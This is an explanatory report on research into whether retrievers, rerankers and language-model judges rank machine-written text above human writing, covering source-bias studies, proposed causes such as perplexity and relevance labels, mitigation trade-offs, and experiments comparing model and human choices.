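# How AI judges may filter out human writing and shape what people see and believe

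## AI systems between writers and readers

Software now sorts, summarises or rewrites much of what people read before it reaches them. Search engines have ranked web pages since the 1990s. Language models (LLMs) are newer. They are AI systems trained to predict text, and they can write, answer questions and choose between options. Companies use them to order search results, answer questions in place of a list of links, compare products and job applicants, and suggest wording to people as they write. Researchers in several fields study whether these systems favour machine-written text over human writing, whether they change what people believe, and whether people notice.

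Suppose a customer buys a rucksack and the zip fails after two weeks. The shop refuses a refund, and the customer writes a review. Some months later, a stranger looks for a rucksack that will last. Several pieces of software may stand between the reviewer and the stranger.

### A review's path from its writer to a reader

The path can begin with a writing assistant, which takes in a draft or an instruction and produces wording. A review the customer types unaided is human-written text. It is AI-assisted text if the customer accepts some suggested phrases or asks a chatbot to tidy a draft, and AI-generated text if a chatbot writes the whole review from a one-line instruction. These boundaries are loose and vary between studies.

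A language model generates text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given "The zip broke after two", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps 0.5 to "weeks", 0.3 to "days" and almost nothing to "giraffes". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Further training on instructions and good replies makes the model likely to follow a question with an answer.

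Researchers use the same probabilities to calculate perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the nth root of 1/P, where P is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each of the text's n words. As an example with made-up probabilities, suppose that after "The zip" a review continues "broke very quickly", and the model had given those words probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25. The product is 1/64 and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent on average to predicting each word from four equally likely options. If the review instead continues "split outside Leeds", and each word had a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, but a predictable sentence may be no truer or more useful than a surprising one. The same text can also have different perplexities under different models.

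Once the shop has published the review, a search system has to be able to find it. An indexing program splits pages into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. This simplified example uses two, the first standing roughly for durability and the second for price. The stranger's query, "Does this rucksack last?", becomes (0.9, 0.1), the review about the zip becomes (0.8, 0.2), and a review that calls the rucksack cheap becomes (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The zip review scores 0.99 against the query, and the price review scores 0.22.

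A retriever does this scoring. Given a query, it searches a store of passages, possibly many millions, and returns the best matches, say a hundred. Many systems also match keywords. The passage ranked 101st is excluded from every later stage, however good it is. Researchers have therefore looked closely at source bias, a retriever's tendency to rank AI-generated passages above human-written passages with the same meaning.

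A reranker then examines each of the hundred passages together with the query and returns a shorter, reordered list. This is slower than comparing ready-made embeddings, so it comes second. Some rerankers are language models that follow a written instruction. The software might give the model the zip review and a glowing one, ask which would help a buyer more, and move the winner up. Rerankers are AI judges, meaning AI systems whose scores, rankings or choices decide which texts, people or goods get attention. The retriever is also an AI judge, although it produces only numbers. When some options are described by people and others by models, a judge may show AI–AI bias, which means choosing the AI-described option more often than human judges do.

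If the search service shows links, the stranger may click through and read about the zip in the customer's own words. If it shows an AI answer, a language model uses the question and the top passages to write its own reply, usually with links to some of the pages. That reply may reduce the review to "some buyers report zip problems", or leave it out. Details such as the two weeks and the refused refund are easily lost, and a text that does well in every ranking can still go unread by any person.

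A purchasing agent goes a step further and places the order. The user gives it access to their accounts and an instruction such as "buy me a hard-wearing rucksack for under $100", and need not see a single review. There may soon be less of a web page for anyone to see, too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a business's agent. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market to move "away from agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human".

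Commercial services combine these stages in different ways, and outsiders rarely know the details. The path can also form a loop, because the stranger may ask a chatbot to write the next review, which goes into the same index and adds to the share of web text written by AI.

### How many people these systems reach

AI search has the largest audience. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. AI Mode, a conversational form of search, had more than 1 billion. By July Google had merged the two into one search experience, and Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI features were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. He did not say how many clicks the same searches would have sent without those features, so the figure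 does not show whether websites gain or lose readers. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, which suggests that people now type whole questions instead of keywords.

Chatbots have nearly as many users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At a briefing in early December, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers, as reported in *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

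It is less certain how much of that use is search. *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, a brief item on the Chinese technology site DoNews, attributes to OpenAI's Adam Fry an estimate that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google. According to a notice under the item, a language model generated the text, so the estimate needs a better source before anyone relies on it.

These are all companies' own counts, and they combine people who sought out an AI product with people who just came across one. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by the research group Epoch AI, cites OpenAI's finding that 30% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025. It also says that adoption can grow when companies build AI into products people already use, such as Google Search. People who get AI answers this way don't have to choose to use an AI system.

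Users of AI writing tools are harder to count. ChatGPT's user total includes both people who want a cover letter drafted and people who want a recipe. Google has built AI drafting into its word processor. In May, Pichai announced Docs Live, a feature that turns a spoken "brain dump" into a document, but he didn't say how many people use it.

Agents that browse and buy are newer and have far fewer users. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in its first month and a half. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the audience Google claims for AI Overviews. The number of accounts also overstates use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* describes internal data from some weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people were giving Muse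 at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million were using it in some way.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that a quarter of Muse's adopters use it daily, that shopping is the most common use, and that the average purchase exceeds $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, and Osmonbekov observes that this arrangement gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover. An agent could therefore favour some sellers for commercial reasons unrelated to whether a person or an AI wrote the product descriptions.

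OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, after previously requiring a $100 plan, and launched them in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI also routes different tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. Different models may therefore judge two purchases by the same person, and a bias that researchers measure in one model may not appear in the other. Google also has an agent, Gemini Spark, which was available in the United States and abroad by July.

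### Three claims that need different evidence

People who discuss these systems often conflate three claims: that human writing loses visibility, that shared understanding becomes distorted, and that people do not notice. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

If a machine-written review ranks above a customer's review, that alone does not show bias, because it may be clearer or more complete, and people might have ranked it higher too. A fair test uses pairs of texts that match in meaning and quality, one written by a person and one by a model, and compares the system's preferences with those of human judges. The result applies only to the system tested. To show that human writers are losing readers, researchers would need evidence from services in use: how often human-written pages appear near the top of results or among the links in AI answers, how many people see them,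 and how both change when the service changes its software.

Evidence from one stage may understate the combined effect of several. Suppose half of the passages in an index are human-written, and each of three stages passes on 45% of the human-written candidates and 55% of the machine-written ones. After three stages, about 9% of the human-written passages and about 17% of the machine-written ones remain, so the human-written share has fallen from 50% to about 35%. These figures are invented and assume the same preference at every stage, but a later stage could just as well offset the preference of an earlier one.

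People's views change whenever they learn something, so a claim of distortion has to be judged against a standard. One possible standard is accuracy, meaning whether people who used the system hold more false beliefs than people who did not. Another is fidelity, meaning whether an AI answer reflects the balance of the pages behind it. If 40 of 100 reviews complain about the zip and the answer describes the rucksack as sturdy without mentioning the zip, the answer is unfaithful even if every sentence in it can be traced to some review. A third standard is variety, and a fall in the variety of texts or views across many people is called homogenisation. For effects on opinion, the basic measure is the attitude shift, the difference in stated opinion between people exposed to a system and a control group. A shift in a few hundred volunteers becomes a change in shared understanding only if many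 people encounter systems that push in the same direction and the shift lasts.

Human writing can lose visibility without readers getting a distorted picture. Machine-written reviews could crowd out human ones but report the same faults in the same proportions, so human reviewers would lose readers with little harm to buyers. Distortion can also happen when every review in the index is written by a human, if an AI answer summarises them badly.

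### What a person may fail to notice

The claim that people do not notice could mean three things. Someone who reads an AI answer about the rucksack may not realise that a model wrote it. They may know that but not realise that the answer is slanted, for instance by leaving out most of the complaints. Or they may recognise both and not realise that their opinion of the brand has improved.

People who know that AI was involved in making something may still not know whether it is one-sided or has changed their mind. Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, shows why this matters for policy. Over 100 billion images and videos carry it, according to Pichai, and OpenAI is adopting it. A watermark can establish that a model produced something, but not that the content is one-sided, let alone that it changed a viewer's mind. Conversely, a buyer may mistake an AI-generated review for a human one and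 still accurately report that it put them off the rucksack.

Each kind of unawareness needs its own test. To test whether people notice AI involvement, researchers can mix texts from people and models, ask participants to tell them apart, and compare their accuracy with chance. For slant, they can ask participants how balanced a text seemed and compare the ratings with a count of what it included and left out. Unnoticed influence, an attitude shift that a person does not recognise or does not attribute to the system, is the hardest to establish because the shift is measured as a difference between group averages. If readers of the AI answer rate the brand 6.4 out of 10 on average and the control group rates it 6.0, the shift is 0.4, but researchers cannot tell from those averages which readers changed their attitudes, so a participant who denies any influence may be right.

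Researchers can measure the same people's opinions before and after they read a text, then compare the measured change with the change that participants report. They still need a control group, because opinions drift for other reasons and people answer a repeated question differently. Comparing only the readers who deny any influence with the controls can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The controls read nothing, so researchers can't use the same question to pick out a matching group among them. Asking whether an AI system slanted the text alerts people to something they might have missed, so that question has to come after the measure of opinion, and preferably after an open question about what, if anything, changed their mind.

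## Search systems that rank machine-written passages higher

Since 2023, several research groups have found that popular retrievers, which select the initial candidates in a search, tend to rank a language model's rewrites above the human originals, even when the two have the same meaning. The groups disagree about the cause, and some retrievers rank the human originals higher.

### How a retriever learns to score passages

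Most of the retrievers in these studies began as BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, or a close relative. BERT learned by predicting hidden words in ordinary text, which does not by itself make a model good at search, so developers train it again on example searches. Each example contains a query, a passage that a person marked as relevant (the positive) and some passages treated as irrelevant (the negatives). Many developers use MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search queries with passages that annotators marked as useful for answering them.

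Training raises the positive's score relative to the negatives. Suppose for the query "Does this rucksack last?", the model scores the zip review 2 and two other passages 1 and 0. The software converts the scores to shares by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, so the zip review gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 0.67. The loss is the negative logarithm of that share, here 0.41. The software adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to other queries.

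Nobody can read millions of passages to confirm that they are irrelevant, so developers need an easier way to get negatives. In-batch negatives are passages that annotators marked as relevant to other queries in the same round of training. To get hard negatives, developers usually run an automatic search for the query and take passages that rank high but that nobody marked as relevant. These look more like the positive, so the model learns finer distinctions from them. The choice of negatives affects how retrievers score machine-written text.

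Unsupervised retrievers are trained without relevance labels. Their developers might treat two neighbouring extracts from a document as a matching pair and use extracts from other documents as negative examples.

### Tests with pairs of the same meaning

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They took two collections of human-written text: SciFact, with 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers, and NQ320K, with 109,739 passages from Wikipedia. Meta's Llama 2 then rewrote every passage. The prompt was only "Please rewrite the following text" and included no search queries, so the model could not tailor a passage to a search. ChatGPT also rewrote SciFact, but not NQ320K, because of the cost.

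Dai and colleagues call these rewrites LLM-generated, though a model made each one by rewording a person's text and keeping its content. Their results are therefore more about a model's wording than about text it writes from scratch.

Dai and colleagues checked whether the pairs matched in meaning by comparing embeddings of the two versions, and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.95. The researchers and other colleagues also read 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. A majority judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all 50 SciFact pairs and 49 of the 50 Wikipedia pairs. Quality was harder to judge. A majority called it equal in 43 of the SciFact pairs, but the annotators were unanimous on only 20 of those. The annotators could have missed a small difference in quality, and they were not independent of the study.

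Dai and colleagues also tested each collection separately. ANCE, an openly available retriever from 2020, ranked a relevant passage first for 38.7% of SciFact queries when it searched only the human texts and 41.0% when it searched only the rewrites, so neither version was much easier to find on its own. When ANCE searched both collections together, it ranked a relevant human passage first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant rewrite first for 24.7%. The total was still about 40%, but the rewrites took more than three-fifths of those top places.

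### Two measures of source bias

Dai and colleagues summarise such gaps with Relative Δ, the human score minus the LLM score, divided by the average of the two. A negative value means that the rewrites ranked higher. For ANCE on SciFact, the difference is 15.3 − 24.7 = −9.4 and the average is 20.0, so Relative Δ is −47.0%. These scores are NDCG@1, which for these collections is the percentage of queries with a relevant passage in first place. Relative Δ can also be calculated from other standard measures of ranking quality, such as NDCG@5, which covers the first five places and gives more credit for a relevant passage near the top.

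Papers print the formula differently. The version in Xion and Nejdl (2026), *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, divides by the sum of the two scores instead of their average. That would give −23.5% for ANCE, but their table has −47.0%, so their figures evidently use the average. They also report −117.2% for another retriever, although the printed formula cannot go below −100%.

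Relative Δ can exaggerate small gaps. After further training, one retriever in the same paper scored 3.0 on human text and 6.7 on rewrites, a gap of under four points that produced a Relative Δ of −75.9%. The measure also depends heavily on how many of the top results are counted. For ANCE on SciFact, it shrinks from −47.0% for the first result to −14.2% for the first five. In many cases, then, the human original probably slips a place or two, so a reader who looks at several results could still find it, but an AI assistant that reads only the top passage would miss it.

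*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, ΔNDSR@5, which is the human share of the top five results minus the AI share, with higher ranks given more weight. The result at rank i has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), so the five weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387, which add up to 2.949. If AI texts hold ranks 1, 2 and 4, their weights add up to 2.062, and the weights of the human texts at ranks 3 and 5 add up to 0.887. ΔNDSR@5 is then (0.887 − 2.062) / 2.949, or about −0.40. The measure runs from −1, when all five results are AI text, to +1, when all five are human.

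ΔNDSR@5 counts every result in the top five, relevant or not, whereas Relative Δ counts only relevant passages. A value of −0.40 on one scale therefore cannot be converted directly to the other.

### Which systems favoured the rewrites

All four neural retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested ranked Llama 2's rewrites above the human-written originals. At the top rank, the relative difference in scores, which is negative when the rewrites score higher, ranged from −25.5% to −47.0% on SciFact and from −7.1% to −51.8% on Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact had a similar advantage.

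Older keyword methods mostly ranked human-written passages higher. BM25, which scores a passage by the query words it contains and how rare they are, had a Relative Δ of +23.9% on SciFact and +16.5% on the Wikipedia passages. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because rewriting replaces some of the words people search with. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, though, BM25 showed no preference between human and machine text for first place.

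Reranking can reverse keyword search's preference for human writing. When the researchers passed BM25's top hundred SciFact results to monoT5, a neural reranker, Relative Δ fell from +23.9% to −67.3%. With MiniLM, another reranker, it fell to −42.2%. In these tests, the rerankers favoured AI text more strongly than most of the retrievers did.

These conditions were extreme, because every human passage competed with its own near-copy and half of the index was machine-written. On the real web, few pages have a rewritten version with the same content, and differences in content would often outweigh a small difference in style. Llama 2 is also an old model now, but the effect is not limited to it. Huang and colleagues repeated part of their work with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, and all 25 combinations of five retrievers and five datasets still favoured the rewrites.

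### The case for low perplexity

A language model usually picks likely words, so its text tends to be predictable, or low in perplexity. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argue that this is why retrievers rank it higher. They think retrievers already favored predictable prose when people had written everything in the index, but nobody noticed until there was a lot of unusually predictable text. Some researchers explain the choices of LLM judges in a similar way.

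Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several temperatures to vary their perplexity without changing their meaning. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Lower temperatures produced text with lower average perplexity, and ANCE gave that text higher average relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on each of three datasets, but each average covered a whole set of rewrites. Averaging removes most of the variation between passages, so perplexity could have little effect on any one passage's score despite the strong correlation.

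Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect with two-stage least squares, a method economists use when they cannot run an experiment. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it. The second measures how the relevance score changes with that predicted perplexity. In 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, lower perplexity went with higher scores, and 10 of those results were statistically significant. They describe the effect as relatively weak.

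A bigger problem with this estimate is that the method assumes the type of author affects the score only through perplexity. With just two types of author, the estimate is the gap in scores divided by the gap in perplexity. If the rewrites scored higher because they were shorter or used more specific words, the estimate would still count the whole advantage as an effect of perplexity.

BERT is trained first to predict hidden words and then to give relevant passages high scores. Under simplifying assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that changes to a passage's embedding that make its words easier to predict also raise its relevance score. One assumption is that the second round of training leaves the link between embeddings and words intact. The theory implies that better language models make retrievers more accurate but also more biased. In the researchers' tests, retrievers that were better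 at predicting words generally ranked passages more accurately, with Meta's Contriever as the exception.

Two later papers tested the perplexity account on individual passages. Xion and Nejdl measured how often, in pairs of human and rewritten passages, the one with lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. They calculated perplexity with the retriever's own encoder, after attaching the part of BERT that predicts words. Agreement was close to 50%, the rate expected by chance, and only 42.2% for the unsupervised Contriever on SciFact. This is evidence against the perplexity account, although the attached part was trained with the original BERT and may work poorly with an encoder that has since changed.

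Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, Huang and colleagues found that the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.021 and −0.033 for five retrievers. The direction fits the theory, but even a correlation of −0.033 means that perplexity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. The theory could still be right, because most of that variation comes from what the passages are about. A rewrite and its original are about the same thing, so a tiny advantage may be enough to decide which ranks higher.

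### The case for training on relevance labels

Xion and Nejdl noticed that all the neural retrievers in the original study had trained on MS MARCO. They tested retrievers before and after that training to separate its effect from that of the underlying model. Contriever gives the clearest comparison because its developers released an unsupervised version that works reasonably well.

| Contriever's training | Relative Δ on SciFact | Relative Δ on NQ320K |
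|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised only | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| Then MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Then the test collection's human text | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Then the test collection's Llama 2 rewrites | −57.1% | −49.7% |

The unsupervised version favoured human writing, and training on MS MARCO reversed that. Training on the human Wikipedia passages instead produced a very strong preference for human text. The three other retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on those passages also ended up favouring human text, with values from +32.6% to +46.4%. On SciFact, the same kind of training gave mixed results. The effect of relevance labels therefore depends largely on which passages are labelled, and they do not always push a retriever towards AI text.

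The results for MS MARCO are less uniform than the consistent shift towards LLM text that Xion and Nejdl describe. Counting only the top result, five of their eight combinations of retriever and dataset moved towards AI text and three moved away, though seven of the eight ended up favouring it. Some of the retrievers they trained themselves also became much worse at search. One had put a relevant human passage first for 21.7% of SciFact queries, but did so for only 3.0% after training on MS MARCO. Contriever, for which they used a publicly released version, is better evidence than those retrievers.

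Huang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels all leaned towards AI text on every dataset. Results for the other eight varied. SimCSE, an unsupervised retriever, leaned towards human text on 13 datasets. BCE, a general-purpose embedding model from the Chinese company Youdao, did so on 12, with a value as high as +0.642 on a collection of climate claims. Of two other general-purpose models, BGE leaned each way on seven datasets, and GTE leaned towards AI text on 13.

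BGE's results are also evidence against a strict trade-off between accuracy and bias. It ranked passages about as accurately as the label-trained retrievers on MS MARCO, with an NDCG@5 of 0.688, and more accurately than all five of them on SciFact.

Huang and colleagues then trained three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. On the MS MARCO passages themselves, Contriever's score went from +0.280 to +0.012, a large move towards AI text that left it close to neutral. Of the 42 combinations of retriever and dataset, 34 moved towards AI text and eight towards human text. After training, 38 of the 42 favoured AI text. Huang and colleagues call the shift consistent. It is common, but in several of the eight exceptions a strong existing preference for AI text weakened.

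Huang and colleagues suggest that labels on human-written passages can favour machine writing because of which passages annotators choose. Passages marked as good answers tend to be clear and well edited, while the negatives come from a more varied pool. In MS MARCO, the positives have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and slightly more specific vocabulary, and AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. These differences are modest, but a retriever can reduce its loss by using any feature that separates positives from negatives, including style.

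With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best score for a passage is the logarithm of the ratio between how common such a passage is among the positives for a query and how common it is among the negatives. Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, 60% of positives are polished but only 30% of negatives are. Being polished then adds log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, to a passage's score, while being unpolished adds log(0.4/0.7), or −0.56. The polished passage therefore scores 1.25 higher than an unpolished one with the same meaning.

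Huang and colleagues tested this account by training BERT on MS MARCO with different negatives. When the negatives were passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries, positives and negatives came from the same polished pool, and the average ΔNDSR@5 was −0.023. Adding hard negatives from the wider collection brought it to −0.097, and using only hard negatives brought it to −0.109. To check whether difficulty alone explained the change, the researchers searched for hard negatives within the polished pool, and the average returned to −0.023. This is the best evidence so far that a difference in style between positives and negatives causes at least part of the bias.

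The two papers still conflict in places, and nobody has run the experiment that would resolve the conflict. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the Google dataset from which NQ320K was built, and found that it strongly favoured AI text, with an average of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl trained on the same source and found that their retrievers strongly favoured human text. They tested the retrievers on the same collection they had trained them on, so the retrievers may have benefited from familiarity with those particular passages. The two teams may also have chosen different negatives.

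### How much of the preference is about length

Llama 2's rewrites are usually shorter than the originals, often by 5 to 20%. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that retrievers such as Contriever favour shorter documents, so some of the apparent source bias could be a preference for brevity.

Huang and colleagues used a different model, Qwen2.5, to write versions that were longer than the originals. The five label-trained retrievers still favoured AI text in 64 of 70 cases, but the preference was often much weaker, and it was statistically significant in only about half of the cases. On one set of web queries, the score for the retriever DRAGON went from −0.233 to −0.016. Length therefore explains a good deal of the effect for some retrievers, but it is hard to say exactly how much because the experiment also changed the model that wrote the text.

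### Ways to reduce the bias and what they cost

Huang and colleagues base both remedies on their account of the cause. One is to train with in-batch negatives only, so that style no longer separates positives from negatives. This cut the average bias from −0.097 to −0.023, although part of that improvement comes from positive and negative values cancelling out. Ignoring the signs, the average size of the bias fell by about half, from 0.099 to 0.050. Average NDCG@5 also dropped, from 0.493 to 0.475, and some datasets had larger losses, including one set of web queries where the score fell from 0.706 to 0.640. Searching for difficult negatives within the polished pool gave the same average bias and a slightly better average NDCG@5 of 0.478.

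The other remedy works on a finished retriever. The researchers took 1,100 pairs of human and AI passages, calculated the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, and averaged those differences. The result is a direction in which AI text tends to differ from human text. They then removed the component along that direction from every passage's embedding. If the direction were the second number of a two-number embedding, (0.8, 0.2) would become (0.8, 0). In the real retrievers, the direction involves hundreds of numbers.

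Removing the direction from human to AI text left between 13% and 68% of the average bias, depending on the retriever. It worked best for ANCE, partly because some of ANCE's results switched to favoring human text and offset the others. Huang and colleagues do not report how well the retrievers rank relevant passages after this change. There is reason to expect worse ranking, because their analysis found that this direction overlaps with the direction from negatives to positives. Removing it may therefore also remove some information about relevance.

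Earlier remedies had similar trade-offs. Dai and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a rewrite scored higher than its original. A larger penalty moved the ranking further towards human text, until it favoured human text, and retrieval from human-only SciFact did not get worse. Wang and colleagues adjust each score according to the passage's perplexity, using an estimate from only 128 training examples. This usually lowered ranking quality by less than two percentage points, but in one case the score fell from 53.72 to 45.88. The adjustment also tends to overcorrect. On a collection of scientific papers where ANCE had almost no bias (a Relative Δ of −1.57%), it produced a preference for human text of +26.26%.

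Whether search systems should be neutral between human and machine writing is partly a question of values. Dai and colleagues note that a searcher may not care who wrote a passage if it is good and answers the question. Writers who depend on being found have more at stake, as do readers who want them to keep writing.

### What is known about commercial search engines

These four studies tested openly available research models, most of them much smaller than current language models, on fixed collections of text. None measured source bias in Google, Bing or Baidu. Commercial engines use many signals besides a page's wording, including links from other sites, the page's age, the searcher's location and signs of spam. A rewritten copy on an unknown site could easily rank below the original even if a retriever gave its text a higher score. But a well-known site that publishes machine-written pages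 might benefit from both its reputation and the pages' style.

Large search companies can also train their rankers on what users click. The account from Huang and colleagues would then depend on whether the pages people click differ in style from the pages they skip. Outsiders do not have the data to check this, and they cannot easily run the paired test because they do not control what else is in the index.

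The laboratory results probably apply more directly to smaller systems. A company that builds a search tool or chatbot for its own documents may well use an openly available retriever and reranker, and have few links or clicks to help rank results. The text score can then determine almost the entire ranking, and the choice between two free models of similar accuracy may determine whether the staff's own notes or an AI rewrite of them comes first.

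## Language models choosing between human and AI descriptions

After a retriever draws up a shortlist, a language model may choose from it, as when a shopping assistant recommends one of two rucksacks. In the main test of such choices, Laurito, Davis and colleagues reported that language models chose AI-described items more often than people did (*AI–AI bias*, PNAS, July 2025). The difference was very large for products and much smaller for scientific papers and films.

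### Design of the experiment

The researchers collected descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models then each wrote a rival version of every text: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

The human and AI descriptions matched more closely in content for some types of item than for others. For products, GPT-4 reduced the seller's description to a list of features, leaving out promotional language, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract. The researchers also told them roughly how long to make the new abstract, because otherwise it was two to three times as long as the human one. For films, the models got only the title and year and relied on what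 they had learned about the plot in training, so their summaries could differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as wording.

The researchers then used the same five models as judges, prompting them to recommend a product from a marketplace, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. Each judge replied in free text, and a second query extracted its choice. The researchers showed each judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. They counted replies with no clear choice as invalid and left them out of the percentages.

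They also asked people to choose between the human texts and the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions, without saying which was which. The table shows how often the AI-described item was chosen.

| AI writer and type of item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4, papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4, films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
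| GPT-3.5, products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the models' percentages from the team's public data, and the results matched the published figures for all 75 combinations of writer, judge and type of item. The one discrepancy was in the design, where the runs on papers contain 93 items, not 100. Żatuchin also shows that the result for GPT-4's product descriptions does not depend on one unusual judge, since the five judges chose them between 77% and 95% of the time.

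### Why the measure is the gap to human choices

The 89% might only mean that GPT-4 writes better product descriptions than the sellers do, so Laurito and colleagues count as AI–AI bias only the amount by which the models' preference for its descriptions exceeds the human preference. They treat the human preference as a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference could reflect real quality.

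The comparison with human choices matters most for papers. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, so the models' rate of 78% overstates their bias. The models chose GPT-3.5's film summaries slightly more than half the time, but there was no gap between their choices and people's.

For products, one could also reasonably compare both groups with an even split, because the two descriptions are of the same item and a buyer who cares only about the item has no reason to prefer either. By that standard, the models chose GPT-4's text 39 points too often and people chose it 14 points too rarely, so people account for about a quarter of the 53-point gap.

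People may also miss differences in quality that a model detects, particularly in technical abstracts. But an assistant is supposed to choose on behalf of its user, so a large departure from what users would choose needs some justification, even if the model is the better judge of prose.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the same human baseline to test AI judges' preference for markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 pairs of texts, four of five AI judges chose the markdown version more often than human readers did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it at close to the human rate. Formatting alone can evidently produce a gap as large as the one for papers.

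### How far the human comparison can be trusted

Laurito and colleagues recruited only 13 research assistants for the human side of the experiment. Six worked on each type of item, so some must have worked on more than one type. The researchers call this human test preliminary and its findings not definitive.

With six raters, one person's taste can substantially affect the average. If all six judged the same number of pairs, changing one rater from never choosing the AI text to always choosing it would move the average by 17 points, which is as large as the gap for GPT-4's papers and larger than the gap for its films. The product gaps of 53 and 37 points are much harder to explain this way. The raters also chose the item they preferred, which is a slightly different task from recommending one to someone else.

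People could answer that they had no preference, and the article's main text does not explain how those answers were counted in the percentages. If the researchers dropped them, as they dropped the models' invalid replies, the two columns are comparable. If they kept them in the total, the human figures are too low. For example, if 36 out of 100 answers favour the AI description, 34 favour the human one and 30 express no preference, the AI description has 36% of all answers but 51% of those that express a preference.

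Each gap would disappear if enough of the raters' answers were "no preference". For GPT-4's product descriptions, 60% of all answers would have to be "no preference" before the choices people did make matched the models' 89%. The figure is only 22% for papers and 17% for films. The product result would hold even if quite a lot of the answers were "no preference", but the other two might not.

Dropping the models' invalid replies can also affect the results. Żatuchin found three runs of 500 trials each in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries. GPT-3.5 made no valid choice in 22 trials of the first run, 94 of the second and 142 of the third. The AI summary won 54%, 66% and 70% of the valid choices respectively, and the published figure is the 70% from the third run. GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries was the most unstable combination in the data. Among combinations with several runs,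 the typical spread was about one percentage point.

### When the first option wins

Some judges tend to choose whichever option comes first, which is called first-item bias. Showing each pair in both orders stops this bias from favouring either writer, but the bias can still hide a preference between them.

A judge's tendency to pick whichever text comes first can hide a strong preference for AI text. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a judge picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content. Because the order is swapped, the AI text comes first half the time, so these cases contribute 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percentage points, to the AI total. In the other 20% of cases, the judge goes by content and picks the AI text 90% of the time, which adds 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 points. The observed preference for AI text is therefore 58%, compared with 90% in the cases decided by content.

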